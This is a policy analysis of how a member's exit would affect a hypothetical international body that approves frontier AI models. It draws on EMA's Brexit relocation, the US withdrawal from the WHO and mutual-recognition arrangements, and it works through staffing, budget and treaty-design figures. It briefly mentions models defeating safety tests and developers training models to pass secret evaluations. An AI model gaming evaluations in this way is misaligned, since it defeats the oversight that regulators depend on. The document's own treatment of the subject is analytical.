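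EMA was due to return to normal in June 2020, but COVID-19 delayed this, and PharmTech reported that the agency might have to abandon some of the suspended work. EMA didn't resume regular publication of clinical trial data until September 2023, five years after stopping, although it made an exception for COVID-19 products.

EMA protected its evaluations by suspending work on evaluation guidelines. A medicines regulator can do this for a while because a guideline on testing antibiotics stays useful for years. An AI body that did the same would soon be using outdated tests, since a new model can defeat a test on its first use, as happened to Britain's Zero Energy test. Designing new tests would therefore belong in the AI body's highest-priority category.

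### The cost of moving and the London lease

Brexit cost EMA roughly €77 million over 2018 and 2019, equal to 23% of its 2019 budget. EMA's financial reports put the cost at €25.9 million in 2018 (*Report on budgetary and financial management financial year 2018*) and about €51.4 million in 2019. *Brexit Costs EMA Almost €60M in 2019* (Brennan, 2019) gives €15.5 million for 2018 and €59.6 million for 2019, but the 2019 figure is the amount budgeted, as EMA's *Decision amending budget no 2 2019* (2019) shows.

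The Dutch government, as the new host, reduced the bill. It gave EMA a financial incentive of €18 million and free use of the temporary building, according to EMA's *Annual accounts financial year 2025* (2026).

The old offices caused a longer problem, because the 25-year lease that EMA had taken at Canary Wharf in London in 2014 had no clause that let it leave early. EMA argued in court that Brexit had "frustrated" the lease, meaning that events had changed the contract so radically that it should end. The High Court rejected the argument in February 2019, in *Canary Wharf BP4 T1 Limited v European Medicines Agency* (2019). Out-Law News (2019) reported that EMA dropped its appeal that July, after subletting the whole building to the office company WeWork until 2039.

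WeWork's American parent filed for bankruptcy protection in November 2023. WeWork suspended its rent payments in early 2024, which cost EMA €5.3 million, according to Euronews' *MEPs call on Commission to foot medicines agency's Brexit shortfall* (2024). In October 2024 the agency agreed to accept a lower rent. In 2025 it paid its landlord €17.4 million and received €3.4 million from WeWork. The EU budget covered most of the difference. The EU's extra payments for the building from 2024 to 2026 total €37.5 million, according to Bonini's *Brexit keeps costing (a lot)* (2026).

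EMA still owes €328 million under the lease. If the building stood empty from January 2026 until June 2039, taxes and running costs would bring the total to about €484 million. In 2020, EMA's board objected to being "forced to act as a landlord" in a country outside the EU and asked the EU for a political solution, but English contract law governs the lease.

Suppose A hosts the AI body. If moving takes the same share of a year's budget as EMA's move did, the body needs about €14 million just as its income falls to €39 million. A long lease could cost far more. The body might also struggle to find a tenant for rooms built to protect unreleased models, since few businesses need such rooms.

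### When a job depends on a passport

EMA's British employees also risked losing their jobs because of Brexit, even if they were willing to move to Amsterdam. Under the EU's staff rules, officials must normally be citizens of a member country, and an institution can require someone who no longer meets that condition to resign. Similar rules apply to temporary and contract staff, who filled 824 of the 854 posts in EMA's 2019 budget.

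The rules allow exceptions, and in March 2018 the European Commission decided not to dismiss its British officials solely because of their nationality, unless there was a conflict of interest or an international obligation. Staff on temporary contracts had less certainty because the Commission considered exceptions for them case by case.

The other 30 posts in EMA's budget were for seconded national experts, whom governments lend to the agency. Their employer matters more than their nationality, because the government that employs them can recall them. If A lends its 30 evaluators to the AI body, it can recall all of them on the day it gives notice. If the body employs them directly, it can keep them after A leaves, but it has to pay their salaries without A's contribution.

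### The World Health Organization without its largest payer

President Trump ordered the American withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026 after a year's notice. His order also paused future payments and recalled government staff working with the organisation, so the WHO lost American money and experts long before the United States formally left.

The United States had supplied around 18% of the WHO's total funding, through compulsory dues and much larger voluntary payments. It left without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. When Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current financial year. The WHO had no practical way to enforce that condition. It can suspend the vote of a member that doesn't pay, but that doesn't deter a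 country that is leaving.

In May 2025 the WHO's other members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20%, but they also cut the planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. That November the WHO expected to lose 2,371 of its 9,401 posts, about a quarter, by mid-2026 through dismissals, retirements and other departures. The American exit doesn't explain all of these losses, because several European governments were cutting foreign aid at the same time. When a member leaves any shared body, the remaining members may likewise be short of money when they need to pay more.

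The International Labour Organization (ILO) depended even more on the departing member's money when the United States left in November 1977, because American dues made up a quarter of its budget. The ILO cut its spending by about a fifth and eliminated more than 200 posts, while some other governments made voluntary payments to soften the loss. The United States rejoined in February 1980.

The ILO could postpone conferences and research for 27 months, but a regulator can't put off its main work that way, because applications keep arriving and developers can't sell their models until it decides.

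### The six-member body without A

After A leaves, the body in the example has 70 evaluators. Each application takes 3.5 evaluator-years, so they can handle 70 / 3.5 = 20 applications a year. If developers still submit 24, the queue grows by four every year.

Four waiting applications may not sound like many, but clearing them takes 4/20 of a year, or 73 days. For the €2 billion model used earlier to work out the value of access, the delay has these effects:

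| Time since A left | Applications waiting | Days from submission to decision | Value of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | €600m |
| One year | 4 | 103 | €308m |
| Two years | 8 | 176 | €16m |

After two years, access is worth less than the €20 million cost of submitting. Losing A's evaluators could eventually stop developers from applying, which losing A's market didn't come close to doing. In practice, some developers would give up earlier, which would shorten the queue for the others. If A banned its companies from sharing their models, there might be no queue, because most of the developers are in A.

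The body could avoid the queue by hiring 14 evaluators to get back to the 84 it needs, or by spending less time on each model. With 70 evaluators and 24 applications, each assessment would get 2.9 evaluator-years instead of 3.5, a cut of 17%. Much of the cut might fall on the second evaluator's checks, which would make mistakes harder to catch.

Even then, the body would be slower at busy times. With about 43 people on each model, the original 100 evaluators could assess two models at once, but 70 could assess only one. If two developers applied in the same week, one would have to wait or both assessments would take longer.

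The budget falls by 35%, from €60 million to €39 million, compared with 18% for the WHO. To make up the loss, B to F would each have to pay 54% more, so B's contribution would rise from €15 million to about €23 million. A 20% increase like the WHO's would bring the budget to only €46.8 million.

The number of evaluators that €39 million can support depends on the body's fixed costs. Suppose buildings, security and computing take half of the original budget, and the other half pays 100 evaluators €300,000 each, including overheads. The fixed €30 million doesn't shrink when A leaves, so only €9 million remains for evaluators, enough for 30 people and about eight or nine applications a year. If each country instead pays the people it lends, the body keeps all 70, but it would still have to find the money for any replacements.

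Developers could fill the gap more easily than governments. Spread over 20 applications, €21 million comes to €1.05 million each, which is small compared with the €600 million that access is worth for the model in the table. A regulator can be funded mainly by fees, as EMA is. But fee income is unsteady. EMA ended 2019 with a deficit of about €8 million, mainly because it collected less in fees than expected. If A's developers also left, an AI body would lose their fees.

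### Evaluators, security clearances and computers

Replacing even 14 evaluators would be hard, because few people know how to test whether a frontier model can help build a biological weapon, and AI companies want to hire them too. EMA had a larger pool to recruit from. More than 5,000 people applied when it was recruiting for Amsterdam, and Europe has a large pharmaceutical industry and many universities that train suitable scientists. A's 30 evaluators might also include most of the body's specialists in one field. The body could then have enough evaluators in total but no one qualified to run the most important tests.

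Some experts cannot be replaced by ordinary hiring because their work requires security clearances. The United States normally grants clearances only to its citizens, and other governments also restrict who can see their secrets. If the AI body relied on A's classified knowledge of biological weapons, the other members would lose that knowledge when A's evaluators left. An evaluator from A who stayed would probably lose her clearance, and B would have to decide whether to trust a foreigner with its secrets.

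A could also forbid its citizens from working for the body. In October 2022 the United States required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. Equipment suppliers pulled American staff out of Chinese plants within days. A similar rule would override any promise by the body to keep employing people from A.

The evaluators who leave would take knowledge of the body's secret tests with them. Even if they kept the tests confidential, the remaining members couldn't be sure that A's developers weren't training models to pass them. Those members would have to replace the most sensitive tests while short of people to write new ones.

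Computing could be the most sudden loss. EMA moved its data centre successfully, but it had more than a year to prepare. If A supplies the AI body's computers, A can switch them off, and if the body rents them from companies in A, an export control could have the same effect. The budget may also understate A's contribution. Suppose A provides computing worth €10 million a year free of charge. A's departure would then cost the body €31 million a year instead of €21 million, and buying the same computing elsewhere would leave €29 million for everything else.

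## What happens to approvals already given?

When a member leaves a shared approval body, the approvals it has already given can stay valid, expire after a set time or end at once. One side can also keep accepting the other's approvals without getting the same treatment in return. Regulators of insurance, medicines, aircraft and medical devices have tried all four options. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention doesn't clearly protect a developer's approval, so the founders of an AI body would have to write their own rule.

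Both the departing member and the remaining members face this question. In the six-member example, A has to decide whether to keep honouring the body's 12 live approvals, while B to F have to decide whether they still trust the four that A's evaluators led.

### Approvals that stay valid

The American insurance commission has the most explicit rule. Under Article XIV of the Insurance Compact, products that the commission approved before a state withdrew keep their "full force and effect" in that state. The state can cancel those approvals only through the procedure that its own law provides for withdrawing approval from a product. The same rule applies when the other members expel a state for breaking the agreement.

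South Carolina used the clause in 2022. It had helped lead the creation of the compact but fell out with the other members over long-term care insurance, according to ThinkAdvisor's *South Carolina Withdraws From Interstate Insurance Compact* (2022). The members voted in December 2021 to keep a rule that let the commission approve price increases below 15%, but a new South Carolina law required the state's own insurance director to rule on every increase. The state left on 16 May 2022, the day its governor signed the repeal.

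In guidance published that February, the Insurance Compact office had told insurers that they didn't have to do anything about products already approved, and that South Carolina would not cancel them. The office would remove the state from pending applications on the day of withdrawal. That date was still unknown, because the law was due to pass "in the coming days or weeks", and the office would not speed up any review because of the withdrawal. After the exit, the Insurance Compact's *Filer Announcement* (2022) confirmed that new applications could no longer include South Carolina. Insurers with pending applications had to file again with the state.

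Updates caused more trouble than existing approvals. Insurers can still sell the old policies to new customers on the terms that the commission approved, according to the South Carolina Department of Insurance's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding South Carolina's Withdrawal* (2023), but they must file every change to those policies with the state. At first, an insurer changing a policy's data page sometimes had to file the entire policy again. In June 2023 the department began to accept the new page alone, with a certificate that the rest of the policy was unchanged. South Carolina took about a year to find a workable procedure for updates, which is twice as long as a model in the example stays on sale.

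Britain followed the same rule for medicines, but with much more paperwork. On 1 January 2021, every licence the EU had granted through its centralised procedure automatically became a British licence, free of charge, according to *Converting Centrally Authorised Products (CAPs) to UK Marketing Authorisations (MAs)* by the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator. Companies could decline the conversion until 21 January, but those that did had to stop selling the product in Great Britain.

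Companies that kept their licences had a year to send the MHRA an electronic file on each medicine, including a history of every regulatory step since the original application. If a company missed the deadline, it lost the licence and had to apply again, pay the normal fee and wait for a new assessment. Until the MHRA had at least a basic file, it would not normally consider changes to the medicine, except for urgent safety problems and threats to supply.

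The MHRA handled unfinished work more flexibly than South Carolina did. According to HSF Kramer's *Marketing authorisations in the post-Brexit world* (2020), it would either decide pending applications for new medicines in parallel with the EU or put them on hold. If the European committee had already endorsed a major change to an existing medicine, the company could make the change in Britain too, unless the MHRA objected within 30 days of receiving the file. If a change was still under assessment, the company could ask the MHRA to wait for the European result and then rely on it.

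The EU's own licences also stayed in force, but companies had to move certain functions out of Britain to keep using them. EU law requires the licence holder, the person responsible for monitoring side effects and the site that releases each batch for sale to be in the EU or in a closely associated country such as Norway. By June 2019, companies still had to transfer only three licences, according to Brennan (2019), in *EMA to Reinstate Some Activities Halted by Brexit*. They had been slower with the practical arrangements:

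| Function to move out of Britain | Medicines affected | Completed by June 2019 | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person responsible for safety monitoring | 335 | 243 | 92 |
| Main file on the safety-monitoring system | 376 | 313 | 63 |
| Site that releases each batch | 119 | 95 | 24 |

Britain was then due to leave on 31 October 2019, less than five months later. The delay to Brexit and the transition period that followed gave companies until the end of 2020. Without the extra time, companies could have been unable to lawfully supply some medicines that still had valid licences. An AI approval could likewise be valid but unusable if it required the developer to keep an incident-response team in a member country and its only team was in A.

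### Approvals that expire after a set time

When Britain left the EU's aviation system at the end of 2020, it agreed to keep accepting existing European safety certificates, approvals and licences for up to two years. This gave airlines and engineers time to get British documents. The British regulator also needed time to rebuild its expertise, because it had handed most of its work on aircraft designs to the European agency in 2003.

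The EU didn't offer British engineers the same period. From 1 January 2021, someone with only a British maintenance licence could no longer sign off work on an aircraft registered in the EU.

Northern Ireland kept following EU medicines rules after the rest of the United Kingdom had stopped, so European medicine licences remained valid there. Applications pending at the exit also continued to cover Northern Ireland, according to MHRA's *Guidance on the handling of applications for Centrally Authorised Products (CAPs)*. Four years later, on 1 January 2025, European licences ceased to be valid there, as MHRA's *UK-wide licensing for human medicines supplementary guidance* states, and licences for the whole United Kingdom replaced them.

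An expiry date gives everyone time to prepare, but it protects customers only if a regulator can issue replacement approvals before then. The two-year period used in aviation is short for an airliner, which may fly for 25 years. For frontier models that stay on sale for 180 days, two years covers about four generations, so the same period would never cut off a model that people still used.

### Approvals that end at once

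The EU took a stricter approach to British product-testing bodies. These organisations, which EU law calls notified bodies, check products such as medical devices and some machinery before manufacturers can sell them. On 1 January 2021 the British bodies lost their EU status, and manufacturers could no longer use certificates from them to put new products on the EU market. Manufacturers needed a body in an EU country to take over the certificate or issue a new one. Britain's withdrawal agreement allowed individual items already on the market to stay there.

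Companies had known for years that the cut-off might come. The British Standards Institution, one of the largest testing bodies for medical devices, opened a Dutch subsidiary and moved customers' certificates to it. A testing company can do this fairly easily, but a government's evaluation team can't set up a branch in another member country to keep its approvals valid.

Switzerland lost EU recognition of its medical device certificates without withdrawing from any agreement. The two sides had accepted each other's certificates under an agreement signed in 1999, which they had to update to match a new EU medical device law that began to apply on 26 May 2021. The European Commission wouldn't update it without progress on a broader treaty about Switzerland's relations with the EU, and the Swiss government broke off talks on that treaty, also on 26 May.

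Swiss manufacturers immediately had to appoint representatives in the EU and change their labels. The industry association Swiss Medtech estimated that this would cost 114 million francs initially and a further 75 million francs every year. The Commission also refused to recognise certificates that a Swiss body had issued under the old law, although the Swiss government argued that the agreement still protected them.

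Recognition of AI approvals could lapse this way even more easily, because the tests and danger thresholds would change often. If A left but negotiated recognition on the condition that its rules matched the body's, the next threshold change could end that recognition without either side announcing a decision to end it.

### Acceptance without return

Switzerland kept accepting European certificates after the EU's decision. Swiss hospitals needed the devices, and refusing the certificates would have hurt patients more than it hurt European manufacturers. Foreign manufacturers still had to appoint a Swiss representative, with later deadlines for less risky devices.

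Britain has done much the same since Brexit. The EU's CE mark shows that a product meets European rules. Britain planned to stop accepting it after one year, but postponed the deadline several times and announced in 2023 that it would accept the mark indefinitely for most goods. It also accepts European batch tests of medicines, although the EU requires companies to repeat tests done in Britain.

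In both cases the country outside the EU had the smaller market and depended on imports. If it had insisted on its own certificate, some manufacturers would have stopped selling there. It avoided shortages but had to accept products approved under rules it could no longer influence.

The positions could be reversed in AI. Together, B to F are a larger market than A, but if their banks and hospitals depend on A's models, they might accept A's approvals even though A rejects theirs. They would then rely on a regulator that had just left the shared body, possibly to use more lenient thresholds.

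### The arrangement for security-tested IT products

The closest technical precedent is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which covers products such as firewalls, smart cards and encryption software. The Common Criteria are an international standard for checking a developer's claims about a product's security. An independent laboratory tests the product by an agreed method and a national authority issues the certificate, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the process in every country. Like AI evaluation, this work needs rare expertise and can reveal weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

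Some members of the arrangement run a certification scheme and issue certificates, while others only accept them. There were 18 issuing schemes in March 2023, and the arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The last seven countries to join, from Indonesia in January 2019 to Cyprus in August 2025, all joined as members that only accept certificates. A country can therefore benefit without employing evaluators, which would suit small members of an AI body.

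Members generally recognise certificates only up to a certain level of thoroughness, which the Common Criteria grade from 1 to 7. The limit was originally level 4, but a revised arrangement lowered it to level 2 in 2014. Members recognise higher levels only if the evaluation follows a common set of security requirements that members and industry have written together for that type of product.

Other members recognise the results of a certificate above the limit, but only up to that limit, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority. A level 5 certificate from Germany might therefore count as level 2 in Canada. An AI body and a former member could similarly accept each other's automated tests, which follow a common script, but each repeat the expert work on biological weapons.

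Two members have stopped issuing certificates but remain members. Britain closed its scheme on 1 October 2019. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Common Criteria* explains that developers showed limited demand for certification and that testing individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole. Britain still recognises other countries' certificates and helps to write the common requirements. New Zealand, which had run a joint scheme with Australia for years, made the same change in October 2021. Common Criteria reported that New Zealand's status no longer matched the amount of work it was doing. Australia carried on alone and renamed its evaluation programme from "Australasian" to "Australian".

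These changes caused little disruption, partly because certificates have a limited life. Since June 2019, certificates have moved from the main list to an archive five years after issue, unless the developer gets an extension. The last certificates Britain issued would have reached that age by autumn 2024. Developers could take newer versions of their products to another issuing country.

This solution depends on having enough other issuers. Losing one scheme out of 18 is manageable, but the AI body would lose 30 of its 100 evaluators if A stopped assessing models, and only five if F did. Members of an AI body might also be tempted to copy Britain and let others do the work. B could recall its 30 evaluators to save money and still expect the other members' approvals to cover its market.

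A country may also stop issuing certificates because it has joined a closer form of cooperation. National Common Criteria schemes in the EU have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to *One year of EUCC* by the certification company atsec. A single EU scheme has taken over, and the countries involved now share more of the work.

The precedent has an important limit, because most countries let companies sell products without a certificate. If recognition ended, a firewall would usually lose some customers among governments and other cautious buyers, whereas a frontier model without an approval could not legally be on the market at all.

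### What is different about AI

The MHRA banned most changes until it had a file. A similar ban would be dangerous for a frontier model. If someone found a way around the model's safeguards the week after A left, the developer would need to fix them within days. If the approval covered only the old version, customers in A would have to choose between a model with a known weakness and no model.

Exempting urgent safety repairs, as the MHRA did, would solve part of the problem. But developers often combine repairs with new capabilities in one update, and a regulator would have to test the update to tell them apart. If A and the body reached different conclusions about the update, the developer would have to maintain two versions or keep everyone on the version that the stricter regulator allowed.

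Keeping an approval in force still takes much less work than a new assessment. If each of the 12 models gets one major update during its time on sale, about six of these updates will still be to come when A leaves. Checking an update takes a fifth of the original work, or 0.7 evaluator-years, so all six would take 4.2 evaluator-years, compared with 42 to assess the 12 models again.

Ending the approval of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, can take effect almost instantly because each answer is a new service. The developer can block customers in one country, though some will hide their location. A hospital that has built the model into its appointment system could lose it overnight. By contrast, a pharmacy can sell the boxes already on its shelves after a licence changes, and the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU let goods already on the market stay there.

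The founding treaty would have to define what "already on the market" means for such a service. For example, it could protect customers who signed a contract before the exit and stop the developer from taking new ones. This would let the hospital keep its service and still prevent a doubtful model from spreading. But a large cloud company with an old contract could keep offering the model to thousands of its own customers, so the treaty would need to exclude resale from this protection.

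Downloadable models have the opposite problem, because the developer can't roll back or shut down copies that people have already downloaded. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend that developers keep those options, and test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, when harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. B to F could forbid their banks and hospitals to use the model, and law-abiding institutions would comply, but an attacker would not. Ending an approval therefore mainly changes who may use the model openly and who is liable for harm.

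The remaining members may also be unable to tell whether A's old assessments are reliable. A medicine company holds most of the evidence about its product and can send the file to a new regulator. But much of the evidence about an AI model consists of transcripts that the lead evaluator produced, using methods that may be secret. If A takes the transcripts with it, B to F will have a summary and a score but no way to check either.

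### Sorting the 12 approvals and two applications

On the day A leaves, it has led four of the 12 live approvals and is leading one of the two pending applications. Suppose that A keeps its ban on unapproved models, and that the 12 approvals and the four A led are each spread evenly over the 180 days. One model's time on sale then ends about every 15 days.

The table uses a 90-day limit for the rule that approvals expire. In its case of one-sided acceptance, A accepts the body's approvals, but B to F reject A's work.

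| Rule | Live approvals in A | Live approvals in B to F | Pending applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay valid | All 12 continue | All 12 continue; the four A led need a new lead evaluator | Neither covers A any longer; another member takes over the one A leads, using its findings |
| Expire after 90 days | Six models reach the end of their sales first; six need a new decision | The eight led by others continue; of the four A led, two need a new decision | A finishes the one it leads during the 90 days; approvals count in A until the limit |
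| End at once | None continues | The eight led by others continue; the four A led end | Neither covers A any longer; the one A leads starts again |
| One-sided acceptance | All 12 continue | The eight led by others continue; the four A led end | The one led by another member will count in A too; the one A leads starts again |

If approvals stay valid, the last one expires on its own after 180 days. In the meantime, B to F need four new lead evaluators. This is a much smaller handover than the 370 medicines that European regulators took over from Britain. But in its first week, a new lead might have to deal with an incident involving a model that its team has never tested.

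With a 90-day limit, A's regulator could replace only two of the six approvals it still needed, even if no new applications arrived, because its 30 evaluators take about 43 days to assess one model. The other four models would have to leave A's market unless A used shorter tests or relied on the body's findings. B to F would need only two new decisions, but these would take 7 evaluator-years of work and lengthen the queue that A's exit had already caused.

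Ending the approvals at once is hardest on A. Its evaluators would need 1.4 years to reassess all 12 models, and developers would have replaced every model long before then. All 70 evaluators in B to F would need 73 days to reassess the four models whose assessments A led, even if they did nothing else.

Developers would also lose a lot of money. Suppose each model is like the €2 billion model used earlier, with half of its profit still to come. A accounts for 24% of worldwide profit, so losing A's market would cost €240 million per model, or about €2.9 billion for all 12. Losing B to F would cost €360 million per model, or about €1.4 billion for the four that A led. Customers, who had no say in the exit, would have losses too.

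Ending the approvals immediately would be justified if the members had good evidence that A's evaluators had favoured their own country's companies. Even then, B to F could start by reviewing the assessments of A's own developers and leave the others in place. A second evaluator from another country checked each model, so the four approvals don't depend only on A's evaluators.

One-sided acceptance could also go the other way, with B to F accepting A's work and A rejecting theirs. All 12 approvals would then continue in B to F and none in A. A could finish the pending assessment it leads, and B to F would accept the result. B to F would avoid a gap in supply and save their evaluators' time. But A's developers would have little reason to apply to the shared body again, because an approval from A alone would give them access to all six markets.

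## Which founding rules limit the damage of an exit?

The founders of a shared approval body can limit what a departing government takes with it, though they can't stop a determined one from leaving. In the six-member example, a full set of protective rules would keep the wait for a decision to about 44 days when member A's exit takes effect, compared with 103 days if the only protection were a twelve-month notice period. No founding rule could replace A's models if A forbade its developers to share them.

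### Easy exit or costly exit

Founders first have to decide how hard leaving should be. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes the trade-off. A government that can leave if an agreement turns out badly risks less by joining, so easy exit should attract more members and let them promise more. But members may then leave, or threaten to, whenever a decision is inconvenient. The others will expect this and invest less. B, for example, might not train 30 evaluators for an institution that A could abandon within a month.

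Most of the evidence that easy exit attracts members concerns what governments ask for. When governments were setting up the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, developing countries feared that weighted voting would favour rich ones. They got majority voting and an exit clause, according to Daßler and colleagues, but nobody knows how many would have stayed out without the clause.

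There is better evidence that leaving out an exit clause doesn't keep countries in. The Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization (WHO) around 1950, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although neither organisation had an exit clause. All of them returned within a few years. Helfer notes that the organisations treated such absences as a pause in participation, and that returning countries often paid part of the dues they had missed.

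Governments have also rarely used exit clauses. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5%) had lost a member through withdrawal by the end of 2004. Some of those exits were routine, such as leaving an outdated labour treaty. But few of the treaties would have restricted anything as valuable as a frontier model.

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements and found longer notice periods for withdrawal where members had more reason to break their promises. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) report that result in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*. They also analysed 619 environmental agreements, mainly between 2004 and 2014, and found that countries were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods.

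Making exit slower seems to have attracted members, which complicates the trade-off. A government worried that others will abandon their promises may gain more from binding them than it loses by being bound. However, few of the agreements had long notice periods, and governments can sign a treaty more easily than they can comply with it. Peacock and colleagues also found that countries preferred the types of exit clause they had already signed, which favours an ordinary twelve-month notice clause over a new design.

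Leaving can damage a country's reputation even when it is legal. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that investors see more political risk in a country that has withdrawn from an international organisation, and that other countries are less likely to sign future treaties with it. But countries that left economic organisations suffered limited material losses on average. Concern for its reputation might therefore stop A from leaving over a minor complaint, but probably not over a decision it saw as a threat to its security.

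### Exit in proposals for AI treaties

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) has the most detailed discussion of exit from an AI treaty. It imagines NATO countries and China agreeing to limit the computing power that developers may use to train a model. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Before the agreement ended, a country could leave only because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

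Finke chose four months in case members found themselves in a race with a country outside the agreement. If such a country bought enough chips to match the leaders and started building a data centre, members would need to be free to respond within around four months, the time taken by the fastest project of this kind so far. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would not recommend a withdrawal clause at all.

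In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under a clause that allowed withdrawal after extraordinary events, citing the threat of attacks by terrorists and other states and the changes in the world since the Soviet collapse. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was more fragile because one country's notice would end it for everyone, and Japan eventually gave that notice. The treaty behind an approval body would need a rule that keeps it in force among the remaining members when one leaves.

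The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on outside pressure. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use economic sanctions where those incentives fail. A country that left would presumably face the same pressure as one that never joined. According to Finke, their conditions for lifting the restrictions include an internationally monitored development project and a consensus that alignment methods for superintelligent AI are effective.

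Both proposals would limit development, so their members would worry about being overtaken. Under an approval body, by contrast, A's developers could keep training new models and would lose only 30 days before each release, so A could safely accept a notice period longer than four months. Requiring A to cite extraordinary events before leaving would add little protection if A could decide for itself whether events qualified, as members can under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

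A five-year term would also be a poor fit for an approval body. The body would struggle to recruit specialists if it might close in a few years, and any member could leave when the term ended without breaking a promise. A scheduled review would let dissatisfied members seek changes without putting the institution at risk. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend regular reviews by all members, so that an organisation doesn't make separate concessions to whichever country complains.

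### Keeping the work going

Most international organisations require six months to a year's notice before a member leaves, and a year is about twice as long as a model in the example stays on sale. But a long notice period doesn't clear away old approvals by itself, because the body keeps approving new models. About 12 will be on sale whenever A leaves.

A should therefore stop leading new assessments once it gives notice. It would finish its pending assessment within 30 days, and that model would go off sale 180 days later. After 210 days, no live approval would have A as its lead. But B to F would have to take over A's leading role almost a year before A left, while A kept its vote.

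This orderly handover would fail if A recalled its evaluators immediately, so each assessment should have two lead evaluators from different members, each with full access and able to continue alone. The drawbacks are that the leads might disagree and more people would have access to the most dangerous version of the model. If coordination added 5% to the work on each assessment, the body would need 88 evaluators instead of 84 to handle 24 applications a year. It should also vary the pairs, because if A and B were always paired and both left, many approvals would have no lead.

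The second lead also needs the evidence. The body should keep the transcripts, the test code and a record of the exact model version on its own computers, with a copy in another member country. Otherwise A's exit could leave the other members with a score they couldn't check. But a central archive would attract spies, and it would probably be incomplete. Intelligence services commonly forbid recipients from passing on shared information without the originator's permission, as Scher and colleagues note. A might insist on that rule for its tests of weapons capabilities and give the body only the conclusions.

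Finally, the body should employ its evaluators itself, on contracts that don't depend on nationality, so that A can't recall them. The body would have to pay their salaries and pensions, and it would get fewer new people with recent experience in national institutes. A could still forbid its citizens to stay.

### Money

A departing member should owe its full contribution until the notice period ends, because the remaining members need that money while they prepare. This obligation is weak on its own, as the American exit from the WHO showed. The body would be safer if it depended less on any one member and collected some of the money in advance.

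If no member could provide more than 25% of the budget or of the evaluators, A would pay €15 million instead of €21 million and supply 25 evaluators instead of 30. B would still pay €15 million but would also supply 25 evaluators instead of 30. The body could recruit the missing ten evaluators itself and charge developers €250,000 per application to replace the €6 million A no longer paid. This cap wouldn't change A's 40% share of the market, and A might object to having less influence over the staff. The fees would also make the body more dependent on developers, most of whom are in A.

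The body could also build a reserve fund equal to the largest contribution, €15 million. At €3 million a year, this would take five years, and if A left after two, the fund would hold only €6 million. An additional fee of €125,000 per application would raise the €3 million each year, but the same money could pay for ten more evaluators. Members would also have to resist spending the reserve in a difficult year.

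### Promises by home states and terms for return

Home states should promise not to block submissions, whether by law or by private request, and would need to write that promise into their export rules. In the United States, for example, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as an export, so a developer might need a licence to show its model to an evaluator from C. An absolute promise might keep home states from joining, so the treaty could allow a delay of, say, 14 days if the government gives urgent security reasons in writing.

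The promise could continue after a member leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy, covers existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. For AI, even one year would give B to F access to about two more generations of models. But A would give up one of its strongest means of pressure, and might demand a veto or a more lenient danger threshold in return.

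Former members need a way to keep cooperating, or they may set up a rival body. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992, helped found a competing body for the North Atlantic, and rejoined the convention ten years later. If A left, it could attend meetings on test methods as an observer and exchange incident reports, but it shouldn't vote or see other countries' unreleased models.

The terms for returning should be clear but not too generous. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that many regional powers leave in the hope of reform and return with little changed. If A could return without penalty, it could leave to avoid one refusal and rejoin when the dispute was over. A fee of half the dues for two missed years would be €15 million, trivial next to the profit on a successful model. A year without a vote or a leading role in assessments would be a better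 deterrent, though it would also make A slower to return.

### A leaves twice

Suppose A gives twelve months' notice but immediately stops paying and recalls the evaluators it has lent, much as the United States did at the WHO. A still lets its developers submit models, and the other members recalculate their votes after it leaves. In both versions, the body has fixed costs of €30 million a year and pays each evaluator €300,000.

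The first treaty's only exit rule is a twelve-month notice period. The body's income falls to €39 million on the day of the notice, and B to F must find €12 million just to keep their own 70 evaluators. Four live approvals lose their lead evaluator, and A keeps the transcripts. The second evaluators checked some of the work, but B to F must either reassess the four models or take the rest of A's findings on trust. Most of the damage happens on the first day, so the notice period gives the other members very little time to prepare.

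The second treaty has the full set of rules, including a 25% cap and a full reserve fund. Suppose 10 of the 25 evaluators from A have contracts with the body and decide to stay. The body then has 85 evaluators, and the other leads take over A's four live approvals, whose records are complete except for any classified tests. Income falls to €45 million, €10.5 million less than the body needs. The fund can cover this gap for 17 months, until about five months after A leaves. Raising the application fee by about €440,000 would cover it after that.

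| When A's exit takes effect | Bare twelve-month clause | Full set of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | €39m, plus €12m from B to F | €45m, plus €10.5m from the fund |
| Evaluators | 70 | 85 |
| Applications handled per year | 20 | 23 |
| Time from submission to decision | 103 days | 44 days |
| Value of access for the €2bn model | €308m | €545m |
| Approvals that lost their only lead at notice | 4 | None |

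The advantage depends heavily on the ten evaluators who stay. If A barred its citizens from working for the body, only 75 evaluators would remain. By the end of the notice period, a decision would take about 94 days, only slightly less than under the bare clause. The fund could pay for the 14 replacements the body would need, but it couldn't ensure that experienced people were available.

### The losses that remain

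Under either treaty, the body loses its authority over A's market, and the evaluators who go home still know the secret tests. B may also leave, and neither the cap nor the fund is large enough to absorb two exits close together.

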